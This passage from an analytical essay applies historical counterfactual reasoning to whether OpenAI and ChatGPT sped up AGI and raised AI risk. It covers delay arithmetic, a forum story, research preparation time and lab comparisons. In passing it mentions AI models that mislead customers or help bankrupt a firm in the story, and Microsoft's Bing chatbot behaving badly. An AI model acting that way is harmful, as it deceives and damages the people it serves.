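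Levy finds this picture of 1917 quite plausible, but he objects that Germany's leaders would have found it plausible too, and would therefore have been strongly motivated to act before it came true. Many scholars, including Lebow, believe that fear of Russia's growth drove Germany towards war in 1914, and the fear would have been greater in 1915 or 1916. Levy concludes that war would in all likelihood have come anyway.

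His conclusion is also a counterfactual, and its weak link is that German leaders would still have needed an occasion for war and allies willing to join in. Levy accepts that someone would have to compare the two histories systematically, and he would start by asking whether the other conditions that helped produce the German decision in 1914 would have lasted another two or three years.

A world without OpenAI is similarly unstable, because the longer Google's lead lasted, the more reason others would have had to challenge it. OpenAI's founders were frightened by the prospect of an unrivalled Google. The critic's scenario, in which Google and DeepMind work slowly with no serious rival, would have given people the same fear. In March 2016, three months after the real OpenAI was announced, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. People who had narrowly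 decided against starting a rival laboratory in December would then have had a new reason to start one. Kevin Scott, at Microsoft, would also have been more worried in 2019 if Google had kept Sutskever and Amodei.

Even so, another laboratory might not have taken OpenAI's place quickly. Fear of Google could have produced a rival that didn't bet on large language models, and OpenAI itself spent several years on games and robots. A public chatbot wasn't enough to set off a boom either, as Character.AI and BlenderBot 3 showed in 2022. Saying that someone else would have started the race is as vague as saying "without OpenAI", so a defender who relies on a redirecting counterfactual should specify who starts it, with what money and roughly when.

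History can also return to its course in some respects while remaining changed in others. Parker and Colin Martin think that with better weather or communications, the Armada could have landed an army and conquered England. They expect England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon, because the next king, Philip III, was much less capable and the empire was already overextended. Lebow points out that even a brief occupation might have had lasting effects that Parker and Martin didn't consider. Similarly, AGI could arrive at nearly the same time without OpenAI, but from different companies and under different laws.

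### How a three-year delay can shrink to one

Even if no other laboratory takes OpenAI's place for years and the AI boom starts late, AI development can still reach a similar point at almost the same time, because some kinds of progress continue without the boom. This argument doesn't require the compute-constrained model, in which the price of computing power decides everything.

In one counterfactual, a ChatGPT-like product arrives three years late, and companies' annual spending on AI training follows its actual path after November 2022 with the same delay. The illustrative growth rates are the same as before. Each year, spending rises 2.4-fold, cheaper chips and longer training runs contribute 2.1-fold, and algorithms improve threefold, for a combined increase of about 15-fold.

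During the three-year wait, chips and algorithms improve by 2.1³ × 3³, or about 250-fold. When the boom begins, each dollar buys about 250 times as much effective compute as it did in 2022. At 15-fold growth a year, that gain equals ln 250 / ln 15, or about two years of progress, so AGI arrives about one year late instead of three.

More generally, if the product is D years late and only spending has to wait, the delay to AGI is

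D × ln 2.4 / ln 15 ≈ 0.32 D.

The result depends heavily on what continues during the wait:

| What keeps improving before the late boom | AGI delay if the product is 3 years late | AGI delay if it is 7 years late |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 years | 7 years |
| Chips only | 2.2 years | 5.1 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1 year | 2.3 years |
| Chips and algorithms, and companies then jump straight to the budgets they would have had | None | None |

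So the LessWrong estimate of three to seven years for a ChatGPT equivalent could mean that AGI is delayed by only one to two years. The commenter who thought that language models arrive a predictable time before AGI would have to assume the first row, in which nothing changes until the boom.

The bottom row may be too optimistic. Companies can raise budgets quickly, but chip factories and power stations take years to build, and without an earlier boom nobody would have started building them. The third row may also be too optimistic, since much of the measured progress in algorithms seems to depend on training large models. Catching up also takes time. If our own history reaches AGI before the other one has had its boom, the delay can't disappear. It could even grow if an early boom leads to lasting improvements that a late one can't reproduce.

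### A detailed history without a safety movement

Most people who discuss a world without OpenAI describe it in a sentence or two, but one writer on an online forum has written a short story about one. In the story, hardly anyone takes AGI seriously outside science fiction. Yudkowsky never talks to Altman, Hassabis or the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and leading researchers such as Hinton never become worried. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist.

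AI progress is slower at first. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories do most of the work, and the transformer still comes out of research on translation. Cloud companies sell weak language models as dull office software, without training them on human preferences. Offices find more uses for them, and by 2025 the models do much of the world's routine paperwork. When a model misleads customers or helps bankrupt a financial firm, companies buy monitoring tools and keep using the models.

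Then hobbyists discover that much larger models work much better. The big companies quietly adopt the idea, and by 2027 they are spending billions on it, using much better chips than anyone had in 2024. Progress catches up with the fast timelines some real forecasters have proposed, but almost nobody has prepared. The systems run a large part of the economy, and safety becomes urgent when it is probably too late.

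The writer challenges people who blame Yudkowsky and the effective altruism movement, which funded much early work on AI risk, for speeding up AI. The writer suggests that without them, AI development wouldn't simply have followed the same course more slowly, with more time for safety.

The table separates the steps that follow from the absence of a safety movement from those that need something else.

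| Step in the story | Does it follow from the change? |
|---|---|
| Nobody influential worries about AGI, and the three laboratories don't exist | This is the change itself, though it combines several |
| Money for AI chips and data centres comes years later | Yes, if those laboratories attracted it |
| Companies sell language models as office software, with little work on safety | Plausibly |
| Hobbyists are the first to show that scale works | No, they also need the computing power |
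| ASML licenses its chip-making technology to other firms | No |
| Companies spend billions without the public noticing | Only partly, since they also have to keep it quiet |
| Governments regulate one failure at a time | Plausibly |
| The technology catches up by 2027, with dangers that nobody notices | Only if the earlier steps happen |

The clearest example of an independent change involves ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the finest features on advanced chips. In the story, production problems during the pandemic and pressure from European competition regulators lead to deals to share the technology with Intel, Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and others, supposedly to protect the supply of chips for cars. The absence of a safety movement would not cause this. The explanation doesn't fit real conditions very well either, because most of the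 car chips in short supply during the pandemic were made with older methods that don't need these machines, and Nvidia designs chips but pays other companies to make them.

Without this step, a shortage of chips could slow the late boom, and the ending would be much less sudden. Anyone using the story as a plausible-world counterfactual would have to remove the ASML deals and see how much acceleration was left.

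The hobbyists are a separate problem, because even the volunteers at EleutherAI, who had GPT-3's example to follow, couldn't replicate it within two years. Hobbyists in a poorer, less excited field seem unlikely to have built such a model first. The next step, in which large companies copy a proven idea, fits what happened after GPT-3 much better.

Some details are wrong for their date. The early models in the story are weaker than GPT-3, yet during the pandemic they negotiate prices better than an average person. Later, training datasets grow a millionfold within months, from trillions of words or word fragments to quintillions, which is far more text than people have ever written.

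If we grant the first row of the table and give each of the other seven an 80 per cent chance, the whole story has a 21 per cent chance. Several rows deserve less than 80 per cent, so the story is a weak forecast of what would have happened. Its central idea, that cheap hardware lets a late boom move quickly, doesn't depend on most of these steps and is much more plausible than the full story. Even so, the shrinking delay worked out above suggests that the late starters would probably make up only part of the lost time.

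The writer says that the story isn't evidence and is wary of basing arguments on fiction. It is more useful as a learning device, which is what Steven Weber called counterfactuals. People who picture a slow, careful world without OpenAI are also telling a story, but theirs is so short that the steps it leaves out are easy to miss. Writing a rival story at full length makes those missing steps visible. A critic now has to explain why nobody in the slower world discovers the value of scale when chips are cheap, and why anyone there would use the extra years to work on safety.

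The writer also claims that a later discovery would by default mean faster progress and less attention to safety. The story can't support that claim, because it shows only that such a history is imaginable. Whether a later but faster arrival would happen and whether it would be worse are also separate questions.

### How experts judge near misses

A disclaimer may not stop a detailed story from influencing readers. Lebow describes a 1977 experiment by the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues, who gave people descriptions of how patients' lives might turn out after therapy. Those who read a description rated that future as more likely than a control group did. The effect persisted even when the researchers told everyone that the descriptions were entirely hypothetical.

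Tetlock and Lebow found something similar among foreign policy experts. They divided the experts into three groups and asked how inevitable the Cuban missile crisis had been. The first group got only the question. The second also read about three points at which events could have gone differently, and the third read about the same three points and an argument for why each was plausible. The more detail the experts received, the less inevitable they thought the crisis had been.

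In another part of the research, the two asked the experts when some kind of peaceful end to the crisis became inevitable, and when all the more violent outcomes became impossible. Logically these are the same moment, but the experts saw substantially more room for a different outcome when they answered the second question. Fatigue or boredom can't easily explain the difference, because it was systematic and the questions were almost side by side.

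Suppose, for example, that someone puts the chance of peace at 80 per cent when asked about peace, and the chance of war at 35 per cent when asked about war. These invented figures add up to 115 per cent, so at least one must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the experiment.

Thinking about alternatives can still be useful, because people also make the opposite mistake. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that once we know how something turned out, we have trouble remembering that we were unsure. Lebow's example is the end of the Cold War, which experts had thought improbable but many of them later described as all but inevitable. The same thing could easily have happened with ChatGPT. Its success now looks like the obvious result of better language models, but bets that OpenAI employees made beforehand show that they expected far less. Records made before an outcome are a better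 guide to what people expected than their later memories.

However, Tetlock reported in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defense* (1998) that experts tended to reject near misses that threatened their preferred explanation of the past and accept those that protected their own failed forecasts. Both tendencies were strongest in experts who liked simple explanations and definite answers. Someone who had predicted that the Soviet Union would survive, for instance, could point out that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded, while refusing to believe that anything could have prevented the First World War.

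Christiano and Habryka could each make one of these mistakes when they argue about ChatGPT. Christiano, who trusts fundamentals, might assume too quickly that another company would soon have put history back on course, as experts with strong theories often did in the survey that Lebow reports. Habryka, who sees more room for chance, might be too impressed by a vivid account of everything that nearly went differently at OpenAI. None of this shows that either man made the mistake, and a redirecting counterfactual can be correct even if the person proposing it finds it convenient.

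Both could check their estimates by separately estimating the chance that, without OpenAI, AGI arrives within a year of its real date and the chance that it arrives more than a year early or late. If the two add up to more than 100 per cent, they have given too much weight to whichever history they were imagining at the time. They could also write down which company would have started the race instead, and by what date, before looking for evidence.

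## From a changed date to a verdict of backfire

Even if Christiano and Habryka agreed on how much closer ChatGPT had brought AGI, they could still disagree about whether releasing it was a mistake. A critic who says that an attempt to make AI safer backfired has to show four things:

1. The people responsible meant to reduce the risk from AI.
2. Their action changed an outcome, such as the date of AGI, and the counterfactual behind this claim stands up to criticism.
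3. The change raised the risk.
4. The action's good effects don't outweigh that harm.

Most of the argument about OpenAI concerns dates, but a verdict of backfire also requires that the action was meant to improve safety and that it increased the risk. People often take these two conditions for granted. A chipmaker that speeds up AI with a better processor doesn't meet the first, because it never meant the processor to make anyone safer. The second can fail too, because an earlier date for AGI could leave the risk unchanged or even lower it.

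### What the founders were trying to do

OpenAI's founders were openly worried about AI. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. When OpenAI was announced that December, it promised to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. The private and public statements agree, which is some evidence that the founders meant what they said, though they may also have been ambitious.

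OpenAI's founders wanted to change who built AGI and gave no sign of wanting to delay it. In an outline he sent Musk in June 2015, Altman wrote that the lab's mission would be to create the first general AI. Showing that OpenAI brought AGI closer therefore identifies a drawback of the plan, but the plan could still have succeeded in preventing a Google monopoly.

The research on RLHF meets the first condition most clearly. When OpenAI and DeepMind published their work on learning from human preferences in June 2017, OpenAI presented it as a step towards safe AI, because a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. Christiano, who had been writing about the approach since 2015, later explained that he wanted to get a basic method working so that researchers could study its failures and fix them. Putting RLHF into products was a separate decision, which a different team at OpenAI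 carried out. A critic who blames safety research for ChatGPT has to connect the research to that decision.

When Anthropic announced its first funding in May 2021, it called itself an AI safety and research company and said it wanted to build more capable, general and reliable AI systems. It meets the first condition too, but its powerful models were part of the plan from the start, not an unforeseen side effect.

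### Is an earlier AGI worse?

The usual argument is that safety researchers have only until AGI arrives to solve their problem, so anyone who brings the date forward leaves them fewer years for research. The LessWrong commenter who estimated three to seven years added that if AGI kills everyone, an earlier date also shortens everyone's life by that many years.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, gives a stronger version of this argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It treats the first "lethal" AGI as a hard deadline and warns that even a small acceleration now has large effects later, because progress is exponential.

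That is true of how capable AI systems become, but as with the estimate for Anthropic, the effect on the date grows only if the rate of progress also rises. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 10 per cent lead brings every later milestone forward by about 13 days.

Conjecture's other, better objection is that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher thinks their own is harmless. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. If a hundred safety researchers each brought it forward by three days, the total would be about ten months.

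### When useful research became possible

In the discussion of *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, one participant doubted that a world without OpenAI's bet on language models would have had any more time for useful research. Much of the older writing on AI safety assumed that an AGI would pursue its goals single-mindedly and take instructions literally, with disastrous results. A well-known example was the Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine that makes whatever the user specifies happen. If asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, it might cause an explosion that throws her out. The participant thought that a machine guided by a language model would probably understand what the person wanted. If AGI grows out of language models, most research from before they existed would have been a dead end.

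The commenter who had estimated three to seven years restated this argument in terms of preparation time, the time between the first systems on which people can do useful safety research and the arrival of AGI. OpenAI may have brought AGI closer, but it also allowed preparation to begin earlier. The other participant agreed with this summary.

If L is the date of the first useful language models and A is the date of AGI, preparation time is A − L. Removing OpenAI delays these dates by ΔL and ΔA, and changes preparation time by ΔA − ΔL. Suppose that without OpenAI, language models come three years later but AGI comes only one year later, because chips and algorithms keep improving. Preparation time then shrinks by two years (1 − 3 = −2), so OpenAI gave researchers two more years to prepare even though it made AGI arrive a year earlier. If both come three years later, preparation time is unchanged.

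The commenter saw that the result depends on whether language models had to come before AGI and, if so, by how long. The table uses a three-year delay in language models as an illustration.

| How language models relate to AGI | Delay to AGI without OpenAI | Change in preparation time without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| They always come a fixed time before it | 3 years | None |
| They come first, and OpenAI widened the gap | 1 year | 2 years shorter |
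| They come first, and OpenAI narrowed the gap | 5 years | 2 years longer |
| AGI can arrive without them | Unknown | Unknown, and perhaps almost none would be left |

The commenter thought a roughly fixed gap was most likely, in which case OpenAI did not change the amount of preparation time. The third row could be right if the boom after ChatGPT permanently raised the rate of progress.

The last row weakens the participant's argument as well as the critic's. If AGI could have arrived without language models, for instance from DeepMind's work on programs that learn by trial and reward, the older research on single-minded agents might have been useful. Someone who calls that research a dead end is assuming that AGI grows out of language models, so they can't also assume that OpenAI rescued us from a world where AGI grew out of something else.

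Calling the older research mostly useless also goes too far. OpenAI and DeepMind developed their 2017 method on video games and simulated robots, before there were any large language models, and it later worked on ChatGPT. Suppose that a year of research before language models is worth a fraction w of a year afterwards. Removing OpenAI then changes the total amount of useful research by

wΔL + (ΔA − ΔL).

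Let w be the value of a year of early research relative to a year of later research. If the first event is delayed by three years and the second by one, a world without OpenAI gains 3w − 2 years of useful research, so it comes out ahead only if w is above two-thirds. If both events are delayed by three years, the gap between them stays fixed and the gain is 3w. In that case, if early research is worth a tenth as much as later research, the loss caused by OpenAI is about four months rather than three years.

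Christiano's experience suggests that w was low. He thought that little work to reduce AI risk was happening in a typical week of 2018. He had also expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other so that people can judge their answers, to start working on a medium-sized version of GPT-3. He was off by about two orders of magnitude, so researchers would have learned little by trying these methods earlier. But he is defending his own career, and somebody who had spent those years on theory might put w much higher.

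### Whether the warning counts as a benefit

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch judged that OpenAI had reduced the risk from AI overall, mainly because its products made public debate about AI more concrete. They were useful enough for people to take seriously, but unreliable enough to show what could go wrong. Another participant called ChatGPT by far the best thing to happen to discussion of AI risk in many years.

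One reply distinguished between good effects that follow from an action and good effects that would not have happened without it. If OpenAI had not released GPT-4, some later system would presumably have frightened the public, perhaps at the same stage of AI's development and with as much time left before AGI. In that case, OpenAI would still deserve blame for the race but no credit for the warning.

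The calculation is the same as for preparation time, except that the date of the public's awakening replaces L. OpenAI gets credit only if it brought that date forward by more than it brought AGI forward.

The participant who passed on this reply also suggested how OpenAI could have made a difference. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 all came out within four months. Slower releases might have let people get used to each new system without becoming alarmed. If so, the speed that critics complain about helped make the warning effective. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had evidence about how the public reacts to slow and fast releases.

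Someone else asked whether Microsoft deserved even more praise, since Bing had behaved so much worse than ChatGPT. The person who answered said that a company that tries hard to make its product safe and still fails is more worrying than one that hardly tries, but admitted that they hadn't checked this answer with anyone outside the field.

A critic might want a history with the public concern but without the investment. One participant doubted that this was possible, because the hype was a large part of why people had become worried. A critic who counts the money that followed ChatGPT as a harm therefore also has to count the concern that came with it as a benefit.

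### A better laboratory than the one it replaced

The LessWrong commenter guessed that OpenAI was at about the 90th percentile of the companies that might have developed AGI in its place. They gave it credit for its charter, its unusual non-profit structure, its published plans for dealing with AI risk and for keeping GPT-4's technical details secret. They also liked OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, though they noted that OpenAI could decide which projects qualified. They gave it no credit for releasing its models, because almost any company would have wanted to sell them.

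Even so, they judged OpenAI mostly harmful, because they didn't think its better conduct made up for the lost years. A percentile shows OpenAI's rank but not how much better its conduct was. A man at the 90th percentile for height is only slightly taller than average, while a household at the 90th percentile for wealth can own many times as much as a typical one.

The judgement also depends on how much sooner AGI arrives because of OpenAI. Suppose that each extra year before AGI lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If OpenAI brought AGI forward by three to seven years, its better conduct has to lower the chance by three to seven points to offset that, whereas one point is enough if it brought AGI forward by only one year. Someone could accept everything the commenter believed about OpenAI's character and still reach the opposite verdict by assuming a smaller speedup.

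The more serious problem is that the guess compares OpenAI with a random company rather than with Google, the most likely replacement laboratory. Google's reluctance to release its chatbots suggests that it may have been more careful than OpenAI, at least before it had a competitor.

In the real history, Google stayed in the race after OpenAI entered, and Microsoft joined through its partnership with OpenAI. Critch thought OpenAI was a good influence but wanted the government to ban Microsoft from training large models because of its reckless releases. Another participant objected that Microsoft could act this way only because OpenAI had worked with it. A fair comparison is therefore between Google with few serious rivals and a race that includes Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, since even a careful company can make the whole race more dangerous by joining it.

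The commenter was also writing in May 2023, six months before the non-profit's board dismissed Altman and then gave way to the staff. That reversal suggests the structure was worth less than the commenter had thought.

### Beating the best rival

Lebow's peaceful Europe of 1917 and Levy's war in 1915 or 1916 are both plausible, but they can't both be what would have happened if Franz Ferdinand had lived. Levy concludes that an analyst has to compare such histories by the same criteria. He takes from Harvey the point that all counterfactual analysis is comparative. He also borrows the three-cornered test from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who wanted researchers to test a theory against its leading rivals as well as the evidence. Goodman had similarly argued that a counterfactual fails when it conflicts with a better-supported one.

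Evidence helps the critic only if it is more likely under the critic's theory than under the rival one. For example, Google and three other companies that could have afforded to build a model like GPT-3 together went about ten company-years without doing so. The chance of this was 60 per cent if each company had a 5 per cent chance of trying in any year, but only 5 per cent if each had a 26 per cent chance. The record is therefore about 12 times as likely if the companies were very reluctant, which looks like strong support for a long delay.

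But if we count Google's 600-billion-parameter translation system as one attempt, the probabilities become 32 and 17 per cent, so the record is less than twice as likely if companies were very reluctant. Most of the critic's advantage came from not counting that project.

At least four histories of a world without OpenAI are worth comparing:

| History | What it requires | Did OpenAI raise the risk? | Evidence that would favour it |
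|---|---|---|---|
| AGI comes years later and the world is safer | Companies won't pay for large models, and researchers use the extra years well | Yes | Records of Google managers refusing to fund a model like GPT-3 |
| AGI comes months later and little else changes | Another company soon makes the same bet | Hardly, if at all | Plans or budgets for such a model at Google before May 2020 |
| AGI comes later but more abruptly | Spending waits, while chips and algorithms keep improving | Only if the extra time is worth more than a gradual approach | Algorithms that improve just as fast when models stay small |
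| AGI comes on the same date with less warning | The price of computing decides the date, and language models come late | No, it lowered it | Progress that follows chip prices even when budgets change |

Google's internal records from 2018 to 2020 would be the most useful evidence for distinguishing a delay of years from a delay of months. Some may still become public through litigation, which is the only reason Kevin Scott's email about Microsoft's fear of Google is public.

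The safer history and the abrupt one are harder to tell apart because both begin with companies that refuse to spend. The critic needs this refusal to explain the delay, but it also leaves a lot of cheap computing power available when someone finally decides to spend. Christiano used this argument to defend RLHF. He preferred that the training run for the first transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because companies that are already spending heavily have less room to speed up suddenly. Conjecture calls this kind of reasoning dangerous, since it can justify getting as much capability as possible out of existing systems.

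The critic's case is stronger if much algorithmic progress depends on large models, as the experiments suggest. Algorithms would then have improved slowly while everyone waited, and the later boom would have been less abrupt. The critic would still have to show that researchers could have done useful work during the wait, and Christiano's trouble with small models is evidence against that.

The history in which AGI arrives on the same date but with less warning has the weakest support, at least in its pure form, because much of the growth in computing power came from larger budgets. Those budgets would have to rise at the last moment and make up the whole delay. A milder version, in which AGI arrives slightly later but with much less warning, is easier to believe and supports OpenAI's defenders even more than a delay of a few months alone.

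Levy finds it ironic that some scholars use counterfactuals to show that history depends on chance, then describe what would have followed as if it were certain. A critic who thinks a few people's decisions in 2015 changed the future of AI should expect other people's decisions to matter in the alternative history too. That is a reason to give each of the four histories some probability instead of choosing one.

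### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

A decision can be reasonable and still turn out badly. Suppose that in 2015 a new laboratory had a 70 per cent chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points and a 30 per cent chance of raising it by three. On average it would lower the risk by half a point (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5), so founding it would be a good decision, even though it would backfire three times in ten.

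A verdict of backfire depends on the result, while blame depends on what people could have known and done. According to Levy, scholars judge a leader's responsibility by asking whether the leader could reasonably have been expected to act differently. To answer that, they have to work out which choices the leader had and where each would probably have led. Courts do something similar when they ask what a reasonable person would have done.

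OpenAI's founders couldn't have foreseen ChatGPT in 2015, since Google had not yet invented the transformer. But they had good reason to expect a race. Bostrom had warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that competing projects might neglect safety to get ahead, and Altman recommended the book in the blog post where he called machine intelligence a threat. The founders could reply that Google's lead was more dangerous than a race. People could reasonably disagree about that at the time, so a bad outcome alone doesn't show that the founders were careless.

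The bets OpenAI employees made on how many early users ChatGPT would attract are good evidence that the company didn't expect a boom. One participant in the LessWrong thread accepted this but still blamed the company's habit of publishing freely for making such a surprise more likely. Another thought the consequences of working with Microsoft had been fairly predictable, but admitted that it is hard to say exactly what was predictable.

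Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI shows how easily people confuse the two judgements. A participant in a discussion on *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on LessWrong, worried that readers would reason that OpenAI was bad, that this had been obvious in advance, and that the grant and the people who made it were therefore bad. The participant wanted readers to know what the grant was for. It came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, who was to help oversee the company's safety work. Judging the grant fairly means asking how much influence the seat seemed likely to bring in 2017, and whether it was worth helping a laboratory that might speed up AI. The participant also thought the grant's written justification took the idea of open-source AGI too seriously, which is a criticism of the decision and doesn't depend on how OpenAI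 turned out.

A decision can also be bad even if it changes nothing. One of Anthropic's early investors argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would probably have funded the company without him. If he is right, his investment can't have backfired by speeding up AI. He still accepts that critics have a fair point under functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as if they were also deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. If a hundred investors each invest because they expect someone else would do so in their place, together they could fund a race that none of them wants.

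Even if an action was necessary for a bad outcome, it may not have been the most important cause. Levy compares this to a football team that loses because a player drops a pass near the end. Catching it would have won the game, but so would many other plays earlier. The release of ChatGPT was one of the last steps before the boom, so it is easy to remember and blame. Google's publication of the transformer may have mattered just as much, but hardly anyone calls that a backfire, because Google didn't publish it to make AI safer.

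### What a failed test leaves open

A counterfactual can pass Lebow's tests and still be false. Failing them doesn't prove that no harm was done, since OpenAI could have made the world more dangerous even if everyone who says so has argued for it badly.

How much a failure tells us depends on which test the claim fails:

| What is wrong with the claim | What follows |
|---|---|
| The critic doesn't say what changes or what results | There is nothing definite to accept or reject |
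| It changes too much of the past | The harm may come from one of the other changes |
| Its assumptions conflict | That history is impossible, but a corrected version may not be |
| Its theory fails in other cases | The conclusion loses its support, but could still be true |
| Its causal chain is very long | Nobody should be confident, including those who deny the harm |
| A rival history has better support | The claim is probably false |

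Only the last of these failures is direct evidence against the claim. The others are reasons to withhold judgement or repair the argument. For example, a history in which nobody founds OpenAI requires the founders to stop worrying about Google, but a critic can instead use one in which the company runs out of money in 2019.

The same tests apply to OpenAI's defenders, because "Google would have done it anyway" is also a claim about a history nobody observed.
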